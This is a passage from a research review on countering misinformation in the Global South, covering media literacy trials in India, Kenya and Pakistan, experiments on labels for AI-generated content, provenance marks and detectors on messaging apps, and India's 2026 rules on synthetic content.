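Democratic Erosion reviewed nine interventions in the Global South and found that four worked, two had no effect and three had mixed results. The successes include tips for social media users in India and in Kenya and Nigeria, although the effect in Kenya and Nigeria was borderline. Another was a five-day text-message course in Kenya, which sent one message a day to people recruited through Facebook. They became better at judging claims and less willing to share false ones, and the benefit was still there 7 to 11 weeks later. The version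 of the course about how misinformation plays on emotions worked best.

The fourth success was a course for 470 students at one Nigerian university, which lasted eight weeks according to Democratic Erosion and six according to Amar and colleagues. They mention it in a footnote as a partial exception, but doubt the result because of the sample size, poor compliance and the chance that the two groups shared what they learned. The evidence better supports a narrower version of their claim, that before the Bihar course no media literacy trial in the Global South had clearly helped people with little schooling or little experience of the internet.

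### Does more training work better?

Democratic Erosion found no evidence that intensive training worked better than light training, and advised policymakers to consider short lessons just before events such as elections. But only two of the nine interventions it reviewed were intensive, and it appeared in January 2024, while the Bihar classes were still running. The table lists the main trials roughly in order of how much training they gave.

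| Training | Amount | Effect on telling true from false |
|---|---|---|
| Video, Pakistan | 3 minutes | none detectable |
| Video, Côte d'Ivoire | 4 minutes | none detectable |
| Video with personal feedback, Pakistan | 3 minutes and a short talk | +0.08 SD |
| Text messages, Kenya | 5 messages in 5 days | better, and lasting |
| Home visit, Gaya | up to an hour | none detectable |
| Village classes, Bihar | 6 hours over 14 weeks | +0.32 SD |
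| University course, Nigeria | 6 or 8 weeks | better, tested only at the end |

One of the longest courses had the largest measured effect, but longer training did not always work better. Five text messages had a larger effect than a home visit of up to an hour. The number of lessons may matter more than their total length, since the Kenyan course and the Bihar classes both returned to the subject repeatedly.

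Repetition alone does not explain the results either. Amar and colleagues cite the six-month South African trial by Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2022) as support for sustained exposure, but that trial improved discernment by only 0.06 SD. Its participants were told whether particular claims were true, while the pupils in Bihar practised judging claims in a group with a teacher.

Amar and colleagues did not vary the number of sessions, because they lacked the budget and sample size. When they compared pupils by attendance, they found effects only among those who attended at least two sessions, or at least three for most outcomes. They warn against relying on this comparison, because pupils who keep coming are probably keener than those who stop.

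Comparing the two trials in Bihar can't settle the question, because they differed in many ways. In Gaya, interviewers taught adults individually at home about political rumours during an election. In the villages, teachers taught groups of teenagers about health under a government programme. Any of these differences could explain why only one of the trials worked.

Face-to-face teaching is the easiest explanation to discount, because the visits in Gaya and the unsuccessful tips in Uttar Pradesh also involved it. Age is harder to judge, since teenagers may change their minds more easily than adults, yet the parents' gains suggest that adults can learn the same things from people they trust.

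Official backing probably helped, at least with attendance. Badrinathan told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it made parents want to send their children and encouraged pupils to take the classes seriously. More than 95% of the parents surveyed said they would enrol their children again, and over a quarter of these mentioned their trust in Jeevika. Jeevika also backed the English classes, so its backing alone can't explain the difference between the groups. But it may have made pupils readier to accept what the teachers said about vaccines, and the trial cannot show whether backing from a charity or a university would have had the same effect.

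Some of the measured effect could also come from better teaching in the misinformation classes. DataLEADS, a media literacy organisation in Delhi, chose 50 teachers for these classes from 400 applicants, including journalists and fact-checkers, and trained them for two days. A local consultant hired the English teachers separately. However, it is not obvious that a better English teacher would have improved pupils' ability to spot false claims about snake bites.

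### Learning about the internet without a phone

Only 11.5% of the pupils in Bihar owned a phone, and 19% said they used the internet. The third session nevertheless covered reverse image searches, fact-checking websites and WhatsApp's label for messages forwarded many times. The classes took place offline, with printed materials and few digital tools, so most pupils could not practise these methods on their own.

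In the surveys, pupils judged statements such as "exorcism treats snake bites". This is a fair test for a village where people mostly hear rumours from relatives and neighbours, but it does not show whether a pupil could recognise a doctored video or a misleading screenshot, or would stop to check one while scrolling. The answers about sharing are similarly limited, because for most pupils sharing meant telling someone.

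Results did not differ consistently between pupils with and without mobile internet at home, so the course seems to have suited both groups. Many of these pupils will get phones in the next few years, and a follow-up then would show whether they apply the general habit of asking who is making a claim, and why, to what they see on social media. The gains on political claims are a hopeful sign because pupils applied what they had learned to a new subject, although they did so in a survey.

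Adults who already depend on their phones describe difficulties that a course may not solve. For *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan*, Sohail, Hassan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 adults with low incomes and at most 12 years of schooling. Most came across news by accident while scrolling through apps such as TikTok and Facebook. Participants first judged for themselves whether a story looked real, and if they were unsure, they might ask an elder, an educated relative or a religious leader. About a third said the proper way to check a story was on an established news channel, but hardly anyone did so. One participant estimated that it would take 15 to 20 minutes.

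Teaching people a better way to check messages will not help much if they already know one but lack the time to use it. A quicker method might help, and so might practice at deciding which few messages are worth checking.

A further obstacle is that the participants described passing on warnings as a moral duty. One explained, "We send it to each other so that no one falls into trouble." Suppose a mother hears that kidnappers are in the area and thinks the rumour is probably false. She may still forward it, because a needless warning would do her friends little harm, but one of their children could be kidnapped if she stays silent and the rumour is true. Teaching her to judge rumours more accurately would not necessarily change her decision. Other participants thought it was right to stay silent when they had doubts, especially about religious claims, and a course could build on this by explaining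 the harm that false warnings do.

Some participants said they had seen so many lies that they found it hard to believe even the truth. Training that mainly teaches suspicion could make this problem worse for them, as it may have for the women in Lahore.

In follow-up workshops, people asked for spoken help instead of text, and for something they could show to relatives in a family chat. They also wanted reasons along with verdicts, and one said a reason would help them spot the same trick next time. The personal feedback in Ali and Qazi's trial worked in a similar way. Sohail and colleagues built a prototype app from these ideas, and 15 people found it easy to use, but the study did not measure whether it improved anyone's judgement. The interviews lasted about 20 minutes each, only eight of the 30 were with women, and people tend to describe their own motives favourably.

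### Cost and the next trials

Amar and colleagues estimate that the full cost of the Bihar course was about $4.84 per pupil, and that it would fall below $1 if ordinary public school teachers gave the classes and one-off expenses such as writing the curriculum were left out. At the full cost, the sum UNESCO spent on its 26 programmes would cover about a million pupils.

The cheaper version is untested and lacks features that may have made the course work. The researchers hired outside teachers because those in Bihar's public schools are overworked and often absent. They held the classes in well-equipped libraries, had Jeevika's staff remind families about sessions, and sent monitors to check that teachers turned up. When surveyors visited Bihar's public schools for a national survey in 2022, only half of the enrolled children were there. Amar and colleagues say the course may have succeeded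 partly because it was a rare chance of a good education, and they warn against assuming that it would work in public schools elsewhere in India or the Global South.

Politics could also limit its spread. John Marshall, a political scientist at Columbia University who worked on the South African trial, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the Bihar result was very promising, but wondered how to persuade governments to adopt such a course when politicians spread or benefit from misinformation. Governments that agree may insist, as in Bihar, on keeping politics out of the lessons. The improvement on political claims suggests that this restriction weakens the training less than feared.

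Marshall's other concern was how to reach adults who have left school. Parents may learn something from their children, but people without children at school have to be reached another way, and most adults will not attend four classes. Ali and Qazi are looking for shorter methods. *Countering Deepfake Misinformation Among Low Digital Literacy Populations* (Ali, Qazi and Raza, 2023) registers a trial with 2,800 people in Lahore. The trial compares an accuracy reminder, tips, inoculation and instruction in using a fact-checking service. The reminder and the tips also cover deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI.

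Badrinathan and her colleagues plan to compare two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools. Both groups would learn about misinformation, so the comparison could help separate the effect of the teaching method from that of the subject. The study would also test the approach in a country where far more teenagers are online.

The shortest of the new lessons is a ten-minute podcast on critical thinking, made with Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool that turns documents into spoken conversations. *Impact of Using Generative AI based Podcasts for Countering Misinformation* (Ali and Qazi, 2025) describes a trial of it. Podcasts suit people who read little and cost almost nothing to repeat. If ten minutes of listening improves people's judgement, the three-minute video probably didn't fail mainly because it was too short.

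## What people make of labels on AI-generated content

A media literacy course prepares people to judge any message they come across, while an AI label indicates only that someone used AI to make or alter a particular message. But a label takes viewers almost no time to read, and platforms can add it to millions of posts.

### How content was made and whether it misleads

The MIT policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content* explains that labels on AI content can have two aims. Process labels, such as "AI-generated", tell viewers how the content was made, while harm labels, such as "manipulated" or "false", warn that it may mislead. Process labels are easier to apply in bulk because uploaders can declare them or software can add them, whereas a harm label requires someone to judge the content.

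A process label doesn't show whether content is true. An accurate newspaper report on cholera would need an AI label if it were illustrated with an AI-made picture of a water pump, but a genuine photograph of a ten-year-old flood, posted as if the flood happened yesterday, would not. Ali and Qazi's AI-made podcast about critical thinking would also need the label.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of politics in India and Taiwan, argues that the usual focus on deception hides the many other ways people use generative AI in political communication. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) notes that even a signed record of how a file was made does not establish that its content is accurate.

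A process label can therefore reduce belief in falsehoods only if viewers infer for themselves that the labelled content is false. That inference will usually be right for a realistic picture of an explosion that never happened, but usually wrong for a cartoon, a translated speech or the cholera report.

### Nine terms in five countries

The largest test of what people understand by these labels covered the United States and four countries of the Global South: Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Epstein, Fang and colleagues surveyed more than 5,100 people in 2023, as Eastwood reports in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* They randomly assigned each participant one of nine terms, showed them descriptions of 20 types of content, and asked whether the term applied to each.

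People in the five countries linked "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They linked "deepfake" and "manipulated" most closely with misleading content, whether or not AI was involved. "Edited", "synthetic" and "not real" did not clearly identify either kind of content. Results were similar across age groups and levels of education, digital literacy and familiarity with AI.

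Chinese speakers associated the word "artificial" with human involvement, while people answering in English, Spanish and Portuguese associated it with automation. David Rand, one of the investigators, concluded that platforms should test their terms in each country before using them.

The survey used only those four languages, so the Indian participants must have answered in English. We can learn little from their answers about how well a Hindi or Bengali label would work, or about Indians who don't read English. Participants also read descriptions instead of looking at real posts. The survey is good evidence of how people who take surveys understand the words, but not of whether they would notice a label on a phone or act on it.

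### Effects on belief and sharing

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post, labeled or unlabeled, with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already flagged as misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated their belief in its claim.

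| Label | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | First | −0.14 SD |
| False | First | −0.23 SD |
| Manipulated | First | −0.27 SD |
| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead | Second | −0.28 SD |
| Generated using AI, and could mislead | Second | −0.34 SD |

Every label reduced belief, and wording about harm generally reduced it more than "AI-generated" alone, although the difference between "AI-generated" and "False" was not statistically significant. Labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would share the post. This seriously limits their value as a safeguard, because misinformation does its damage by spreading.

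A label's prominence may matter as much as its wording. In a Canadian survey experiment, The Dais' *Human or AI* found that small AI labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. Only a label that covered the whole post until the viewer removed it made a difference, and no social media platform used this kind of label.

Labels seem to have less effect on written arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written case for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and the third was told nothing about the author. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. In the AI group, 94.6% believed the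 label, but the group's support rose about as much as that of people who saw no label, with a difference of 0.11 points (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The labels did not detectably change accuracy ratings or willingness to share either.

The study by Gallegos and colleagues is weaker evidence against labels than its title suggests. The label described the AI model as an expert, which may have reassured people. The researchers had also corrected the factual errors in the messages, so readers had no falsehoods to reject and were not making a mistake if they still accepted an argument after learning that AI wrote it.

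*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) describes a British experiment that showed a random sample of 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. A closing line that credited the article to ChatGPT slightly lowered its perceived accuracy, by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. The line also reduced interest in the policy, but support for it stayed about the same.

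These results may differ because images and arguments persuade people differently. A picture of an explosion persuades because it looks like proof that the explosion happened, and viewers lose that proof once they learn that AI made the picture. An argument for paying athletes rests on reasons that are equally good or bad whether a person or AI wrote them. If so, process labels should work best against fabricated photographs and recordings and worst against persuasive text, but none of these experiments compared the two directly.

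### Effects on posts without a label

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, so a label that made people doubt everything would have appeared to work. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 posts. Half of the posts had AI-made images and half ordinary ones, and half of each type made a true claim. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI-made image, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

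Labels helped slightly, as intended, with false claims illustrated by AI images. People correctly rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it was not. But people in the two groups that saw labels were more likely than the control group to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 against the control group's 0.47 on a measure where zero means guessing. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, but labels did not bring the hoped-for improvement.

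Participants apparently took a label as a judgment on whether the claim was true, and a missing label as a sign that it was. The experiment may have encouraged this by telling them to identify posts with false claims. But people scrolling quickly have even more reason to use a label as a shortcut. About three-quarters of those who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms. As with some other measures, this support was stronger than the results justify.

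The loss of belief in true claims may matter little for news today, because few newsrooms illustrate reports with realistic AI images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found so few suitable posts that they had to write true captions for AI images themselves. It would matter more for a health ministry or charity that can't afford photographers and actors and uses AI-made pictures or videos instead, since the label could make its correct advice less believable.

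The effect on unlabelled posts also appeared in Germany, but was less worrying there. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. In the two treatment groups, three of those six were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants said whether they thought the event in each image had happened. The labels lowered this belief by 0.27 and 0.28 SD, so the "Misleading" label had no advantage in Germany. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 SD. Most of that rise seems to have been for genuine photographs, where more belief is an improvement. The rise for unlabelled AI images was smaller and not statistically significant.

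A small effect on unlabelled posts can outweigh a large one on labelled posts, because there are usually far more posts without a label. If 10 of 100 false posts were labelled and the German figures applied, belief would fall by 0.27 SD for those 10 and rise by 0.057 SD for the other 90, so average belief would rise by about 0.02 SD. Platforms would need to label about 17 of the 100 to keep average belief from rising. These estimates assume that unlabelled falsehoods gain as much belief as the average unlabelled image did in Germany, and that people infer as much from a missing label when labels are rare, but neither assumption is certain.

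Reaching that share may be hard in countries where most visual misinformation doesn't involve AI. Presenting an old photograph as new is a common trick on Indian social media, and AI labels don't apply to it. Even for deepfakes, an audit cited in LeeYouk found platform labels on only a third of those experts had identified.

### Three trials in China

We found only three label experiments from the Global South that measured effects on belief or behaviour, all of them Chinese. All three recruited participants through Credamo, an online survey platform. There may be other experiments, but we found none from India, Brazil, Africa or Southeast Asia.

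Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy, Message Credibility*, compared 400 people who saw labels with 400 who did not. Each person read a true and a false news item and a true and a false advertisement, on subjects such as health and food. The label was a yellow warning sign with the words "Content generated by AI". It had no detectable effect on how accurate or credible people found the texts. A trial with groups of this size would miss an effect of 0.14 SD, the size of the plain AI label's effect in the United States, about half the time.

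The label did affect sharing, but in the wrong direction. The table gives average willingness to share on a seven-point scale, for news and advertisements combined.

| | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| True texts | 5.07 | 4.88 |
| False texts | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Discernment in sharing | 1.34 | 1.05 |

Discernment fell by about a fifth, although Li and Yang describe the effect as very small by the usual statistical standards. Two features of the trial make the result hard to trust. Li and Yang filled the group with labels before the group without them, instead of assigning participants at random. The true texts were also real articles and advertisements written by people, so the label on them was wrong. Readers became less willing to share these texts, but this is better evidence of how mislabelling harms honest writers than of how an accurate label works.

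Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of AI content labeling*, tested the hedged wording that platforms use when they are unsure whether content is AI-generated. They showed 760 people short videos with no label, with "Content generated by AI", or with "Suspected AI, please verify". In the first experiment, people's intention to avoid such content averaged 3.37 out of 7 without a label, 3.67 with the clear label and 4.05 with the hedged one. Only the hedged label differed significantly from no label. In the second experiment, avoidance was again higher with the hedged label than with no label, by 0.88 SD.

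Gong and colleagues attribute this to the discomfort of conflicting signals, because the video looks real but the platform hints that it isn't. A simpler reason is that checking takes effort, and few people will spend minutes verifying a short video when they can swipe to the next one. Avoiding a fake video does no harm, but platforms would use hedged labels where they make the most mistakes, so the labels would also drive people away from genuine videos.

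The third trial used a harmless video about a time-management method. Liu and Lu (2026), in *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, found that an AI label lowered the video's perceived authenticity among 617 students by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale but did not detectably change trust or willingness to share. The label's effect did not clearly differ between a sharp copy and a heavily compressed one, a useful comparison for countries where many people have slow connections.

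In China, broadly as in the West, a plain AI label makes content seem a little less authentic and barely discourages sharing. But the Chinese participants were well educated. In Li and Yang's study 92% had a degree, and Liu and Lu recruited only students. Only studies in the United States and Europe provide evidence that mentioning harm adds to a label's effect, that labels make unlabelled falsehoods more believable, or that written arguments are as persuasive with a label as without one.

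### Reading, understanding and trusting a label

A label can't help people who don't notice or can't read it, such as many of the villagers in the trial of Facebook's tips. Some people who read well also have trouble with labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite interviews in which visually impaired people struggled with visual cues about AI content, especially when the design was poor or inconsistent.

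An icon might avoid the reading problem, but viewers have to learn its meaning first. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label designs that varied in icon, colour, position, tone and amount of detail. All ten led people to believe that the content was made or edited with AI. Trust in the label depended on the design, but no design changed how people engaged with the post. Wang and colleagues added a round "AI" icon to their closing line, so their result can't show the effect of the icon alone. Their icon also requires some reading because it consists of two Latin letters.

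A spoken notice at the start of a video or voice note would suit people who read little, and the low-income Pakistanis whom Sohail and colleagues interviewed asked for spoken help. The notice would have to be in the listener's language, and a mistranslated term could mislead people, as "artificial" might in China. Platforms would also have to choose the wording, since "This voice is not real" and "a computer made this recording" may suggest different things to someone who has never heard of a cloned voice.

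People also need some idea of what AI is. Even in Britain in mid-2024, 53% of the people Wang and colleagues asked said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. Explaining it to people before they read the article reduced the label's effect on how accurate they thought the article was. Perhaps those who knew little took the label as a general warning, and the explanation made AI seem more ordinary. If so, a label could lower belief most among the people who understand it least, and for the wrong reason. Similarly, in experiments by Altay and Gilardi, which Wittenberg and colleagues summarise, people distrusted headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true, because they assumed that AI had invented the whole story.

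In a country where most people have little experience of AI, the first labels might have a strong effect that fades as AI-made content becomes familiar. They might equally have no effect, if viewers ignore a term they don't recognise. The five-country survey can't settle this, because its participants were comfortable enough online to take it.

The last requirement is trust in whoever applies the label. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups with 18 Americans and Europeans, some participants suspected that platforms would apply the rules selectively. In the survey that followed, 67% of the people who had seen only correct labels thought they had noticed unlabeled AI images. The question was leading, but the result suggests that people doubt labels from the start, even accurate ones.

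That doubt will probably be greater where people suspect a platform of giving in to the government. An official could press a company to put an AI label on genuine footage of police violence. Hameleers and Marquart, whom Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite, found that misinformation labels applied maliciously can make authentic content less credible. Politicians can also use public awareness of deepfakes to dismiss a real recording as AI, and viewers who have seen many labels may find the excuse more plausible.

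Some viewers don't care how a video was made. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), researchers sorted social media comments on political footage from Sudan by whether the commenter trusted it, and needed a separate category for people who didn't think it mattered whether the footage was real. Other commenters judged the story around the footage more than the footage itself. Someone who already believes that the army committed a massacre may accept that one video of it is fake and still believe in the massacre just as firmly.

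## Detection, provenance data and forwarding limits on messaging apps

To label a video as AI-generated, a platform has to know that AI made it. It may learn this from the uploader, from a mark the AI tool left in the file, or from software that detects traces of AI in the picture and sound. All three methods are harder to use on messaging apps. For example, someone in Lucknow might use a commercial AI tool to make a realistic clip of a bridge collapsing and post it on Instagram. A stranger might then download the clip and pass it on until it reaches a family's WhatsApp group.

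### What the AI tool writes into the file

A tool can mark the clip in several ways, and many tools use more than one:

- Metadata is information stored in the file next to the video, such as the name of the software that made it. Anyone can edit or delete it with a free program.
- A signed record is metadata with a digital signature. The main standard for these is called C2PA. If someone alters the record or the video, the signature no longer matches. Deleting the whole record leaves no sign that it ever existed.
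- An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that matching software can find. Copying the picture copies the watermark too.
- A visible watermark is a logo or a line of text in the picture, which an editor can crop.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used ten popular tools to make 17 photorealistic images and videos. Fifteen had machine-readable marks, and the other two had only a visible logo. Marking is therefore already common among commercial tools. The EU has required it since August 2026, with a four-month grace period for tools already on the market. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer can usually leave the marks out.

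### What happens when the clip is uploaded

Rijsbosch and colleagues then posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Neither TikTok nor YouTube labelled the files from OpenAI, even though they contained ordinary metadata, a signed record and an invisible watermark.

When the researchers downloaded the files again, most of the marks were gone. Only those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can read remained. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI mark into the file. So even if Instagram labels the bridge video correctly, the copy that the stranger downloads won't have that label, and it has probably lost its metadata and signed record.

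Any step that creates a new file can have the same effect. Compression re-encodes a video to save data, and the metadata disappears unless the software copies it across. A screen recording is worse, because the new file's metadata may accurately describe a recording made on an ordinary phone rather than the original video. Invisible watermarks should last longer because they are part of the picture, although cropping and heavy compression can weaken them. The audit did not cover WhatsApp, but watermarks survived on the public platforms, which is a hopeful sign. However, they help only people who have the right software and think to use it.

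Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise earlier audits, which found lower rates of labelling. The research organisation AI Forensics looked at AI-made posts in search results in June 2025, Kuipers (2025) looked at posts with AI hashtags, and the publication Indicator uploaded files from Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's models in 2026.

| Audit | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, posts found by search | about half | under a quarter | not covered | not covered |
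| Kuipers, posts with AI hashtags | 38% | not covered | 52% | not covered |
| Indicator, test uploads | about a third | 14% | about half | not covered |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, test uploads | 59% | 82% | 63% | 41% |

Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% is encouraging, though the two sets of test files came from different tools. The tests also make the platforms look better than they would in real use, because the researchers left the marks in place, while someone trying to deceive people has a reason to remove them.

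The results for posts already in circulation are worse. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts in August 2026 and examined 500 closely. Of the deepfakes they identified, 43 came from searches for sensitive words such as "flood" and "war", and only 14 of those 43 carried a platform's label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. Users can also miss some labels, because only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's are visible without opening the post's description.

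### What encryption leaves possible

When someone sends a video to a family group on WhatsApp, their phone encrypts it with keys that only the members' phones hold. WhatsApp's servers therefore can't check it as Instagram's can, by searching it for provenance marks, running a detector on it or comparing it with a list of debunked videos.

The app on each phone can still read the video, before encrypting it or after decrypting it. It could look for a signed record and show a label without telling the company anything. The bridge video has probably lost its record by the time it reaches the family, so this would help mainly with files that come straight from an AI tool. A detector on the phone could examine files without marks, but it would use up battery and storage on cheap phones, and forgers could test their videos against it. Software that inspects private messages would also alarm people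 who distrust their government, since a later update could make it report what it finds.

WhatsApp has begun with its channels, which broadcast to followers. Agarwal (2026), in *WhatsApp is making it easier for channel admins to label AI-generated posts*, reports that the company is testing a label that administrators apply to AI-made photos and videos. The label depends on administrators' honesty, and the fake bridge video would reach the family group without one.

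That leaves the members. Someone who doubts the clip can send it to a tipline or upload it to a detection service.

### How detectors work

Developers build a detector by training a model to tell apart thousands of genuine and AI-made files. The model may pick up on unusual noise in the pixels, small jumps between frames, or lips slightly out of sync with the sound. It gives each new file a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a file counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files.

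Detectors are likely to make more mistakes on WhatsApp in the Global South than in the laboratory. Compression discards fine detail, which contains many of the traces that detectors look for. A model trained mostly on English speech has processed few genuine Hausa or Bhojpuri voice notes, so it may mistake an unfamiliar accent or a cheap microphone for signs of a cloned voice. Faces that are rare in the training data cause similar problems. Some detectors lose more accuracy than others, so a newsroom in Kano should test one on local recordings that have already passed through WhatsApp rather than rely on the accuracy the developer advertises.

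How well AI-image detection works depends heavily on which tool made the image. In *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, Chauchard and Garimella (2026) used the AI model Gemma 3 as a first filter to find AI-made images. In a test set, it caught 98% of the images made with Stable Diffusion XL but only 49% of those made with FLUX.1. Images from the most photorealistic generators were the hardest to detect, so the filter did worst on the images most likely to fool people.

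Careful viewers make mistakes too. In the EU audit, the researchers found no clear signs of AI in five posts that the platforms had labelled as AI-made. Automatic detection may have helped the platforms label some of these. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026, and it labelled one of the test videos that had only a visible logo. YouTube lets creators remove the system's labels, which is a sensible precaution against false alarms but also allows dishonest creators to remove correct labels.

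Software can also try to predict whether an image is misinformation, however it was made. Garimella and Eckles (2020), in *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, had some success with this on viral images from Indian WhatsApp groups, but the predictions became unreliable as the content changed. A detector trained on one election's rumours will probably need retraining for the next.

### Why false alarms matter

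A detector's usefulness depends on what share of the files it examines are fake. For example, a detector might catch 90% of AI-made images and wrongly flag 5% of genuine ones. If it scanned 10,000 images from family chats and 110 were AI-made, it would correctly flag 99 of those and wrongly flag about 495 genuine pictures, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

The same detector's flags are much more reliable at a tipline, because people send in only what they doubt. If 25 of every 100 files are AI-made, it correctly flags about 22 and wrongly flags about 4, so roughly six out of seven flags are right. Detectors therefore suit tiplines much better than apps that scan every message. A person still has to check the results, because a wrongly flagged file might be genuine footage of police violence.

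In Chauchard and Garimella's study, an AI model checked a random tenth of 2.1 million images, a second model checked its results, and experts reviewed the 3,158 images that were flagged. The study's final figure of 0.7% of the sample implies that about 1,500 of these were AI-made, so roughly half of the flags were false alarms even after the second model's check.

Local developers could reduce some of these errors by training on local data. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) lists three Indian projects that the government mentions in connection with deepfakes: Saakshya, a detection system from two of the Indian Institutes of Technology; AI Vishleshak, which looks for forged audio and video; and a real-time detector of cloned voices. It gives no error rates for them.

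### India's rules on synthetic content

In October 2025, India's electronics ministry published draft rules to tackle the problem at an earlier stage, by putting duties on AI tools and platforms. WITNESS (2025), which helps people use video to defend human rights, commented on the draft. The permanent identifier it proposed might help these people prove that their footage is genuine, or help the police find out who filmed it, depending on what the identifier records.

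The ministry issued the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February (Bar and Bench, 2026; SCC Online, 2026). They apply to what the ministry calls synthetically generated information. According to *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* on Vikaspedia, an Indian public information portal, this is audio, images or video that a computer has created or altered to appear real and that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Obvious cartoons and AI-written text rumours fall outside the definition, and routine edits made in good faith are exempt.

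The main duties are these:

- A company whose tool makes such content has to label it and, where technically feasible, add permanent metadata or an identifier. The rules also forbid the removal of these marks.
- A large social media platform has to ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer before publication, and label the content if it is.

The ban on removing marks addresses the failure found by the EU audit, where platforms strip marks from uploads, but it can do little about a user who records a screen. The draft would have accepted either a label or embedded metadata (Courtbook, 2025). It also required a label to cover 10% of the picture, but the final version requires only that the label be prominent.

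It is less clear how far the platform duties apply to private chats. They concern users who "display, upload or publish" information, which describes an Instagram post better than a private message. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026) stresses that large platforms must verify what users declare. WhatsApp could ask a sender whether a clip is AI-made, but its servers cannot check the answer.

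The rules also shortened the time that companies have to respond to orders and complaints:

| Reason for removal or response | Earlier deadline | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court or government order about unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| General complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

A removal order can take the bridge video off Instagram but leaves the copies on people's phones. Fact-checkers often need more than the three hours allowed to investigate a video, so companies have a strong incentive to remove it before checking it. Free-speech advocates fear that companies will remove lawful posts as a result, according to *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026).

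### What changed after February

The three-hour deadline had been in force since February 2026, but Indian press reports that August disagreed about whether it was already law. IANS reported that the junior minister Jitin Prasada told parliament on 6 August that it was an existing requirement. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) presented it as a draft, and Singh also wrote of suggested changes.

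Other changes were only proposals. In April the ministry suggested that a label should stay visible for the whole length of a video (draft wording quoted in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). ThePrint explains that a notice in the opening seconds would no longer be enough. The ministry took comments until 7 May. A second proposal would make the ministry's advisories and guidelines binding on platforms. An official still described this as a possible next step in Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) on 22 August.

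The continuous label could matter more for messaging apps than anything in the February rules. If the AI tool writes the label into the picture, it will survive compression, screen recording and most cuts, and recipients will see it without special software. But a label that Instagram displays over the video will disappear when somebody downloads the file. The draft wording concerns how the label is displayed, so platforms might be able to choose the overlay.

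In November 2026 the government also asked streaming services and news sites to take more care in nine areas, including AI-generated content and the time-stamping of visuals (Hindustan Times, *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals*, 2026). Satellite television channels had received similar directions less than two weeks earlier. A date on a news clip makes it harder to pass off old footage as new, but only if the date is still there when the clip reaches WhatsApp.

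### How much of what people receive is AI-made

Chauchard and Garimella collected WhatsApp data from 3,547 people in nine districts of Uttar Pradesh during India's 2024 general election. Participants donated the data using the tool described in *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), which removes names and blurs faces on the person's own device before anything reaches the researchers. The donations covered about 6,500 groups and 2.1 million images from March to July 2024.

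The researchers found that 0.7% of the images they checked were AI-generated. After adjusting for AI images that their filter missed, they estimate the share at about 1.1% (interval 0.9% to 1.8%), which they treat as a lower bound. Two-thirds of the AI images were greetings, motivational quotes, devotional pictures and similar content, and another 23% were art or entertainment. Only 3.7% were explicitly political. At these rates, about 110 of every 10,000 images would be AI-generated, and about four of those would be political.

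Misinformation was rare among the AI images. It was mostly false health claims and idealised pictures of infrastructure. Of the small number of partisan images, 84% favoured the BJP. Chauchard and Garimella think that making convincing AI content took too much effort in 2024, when a simple edit or a misleading caption worked at least as well. They also think people were sceptical of glossy synthetic pictures.

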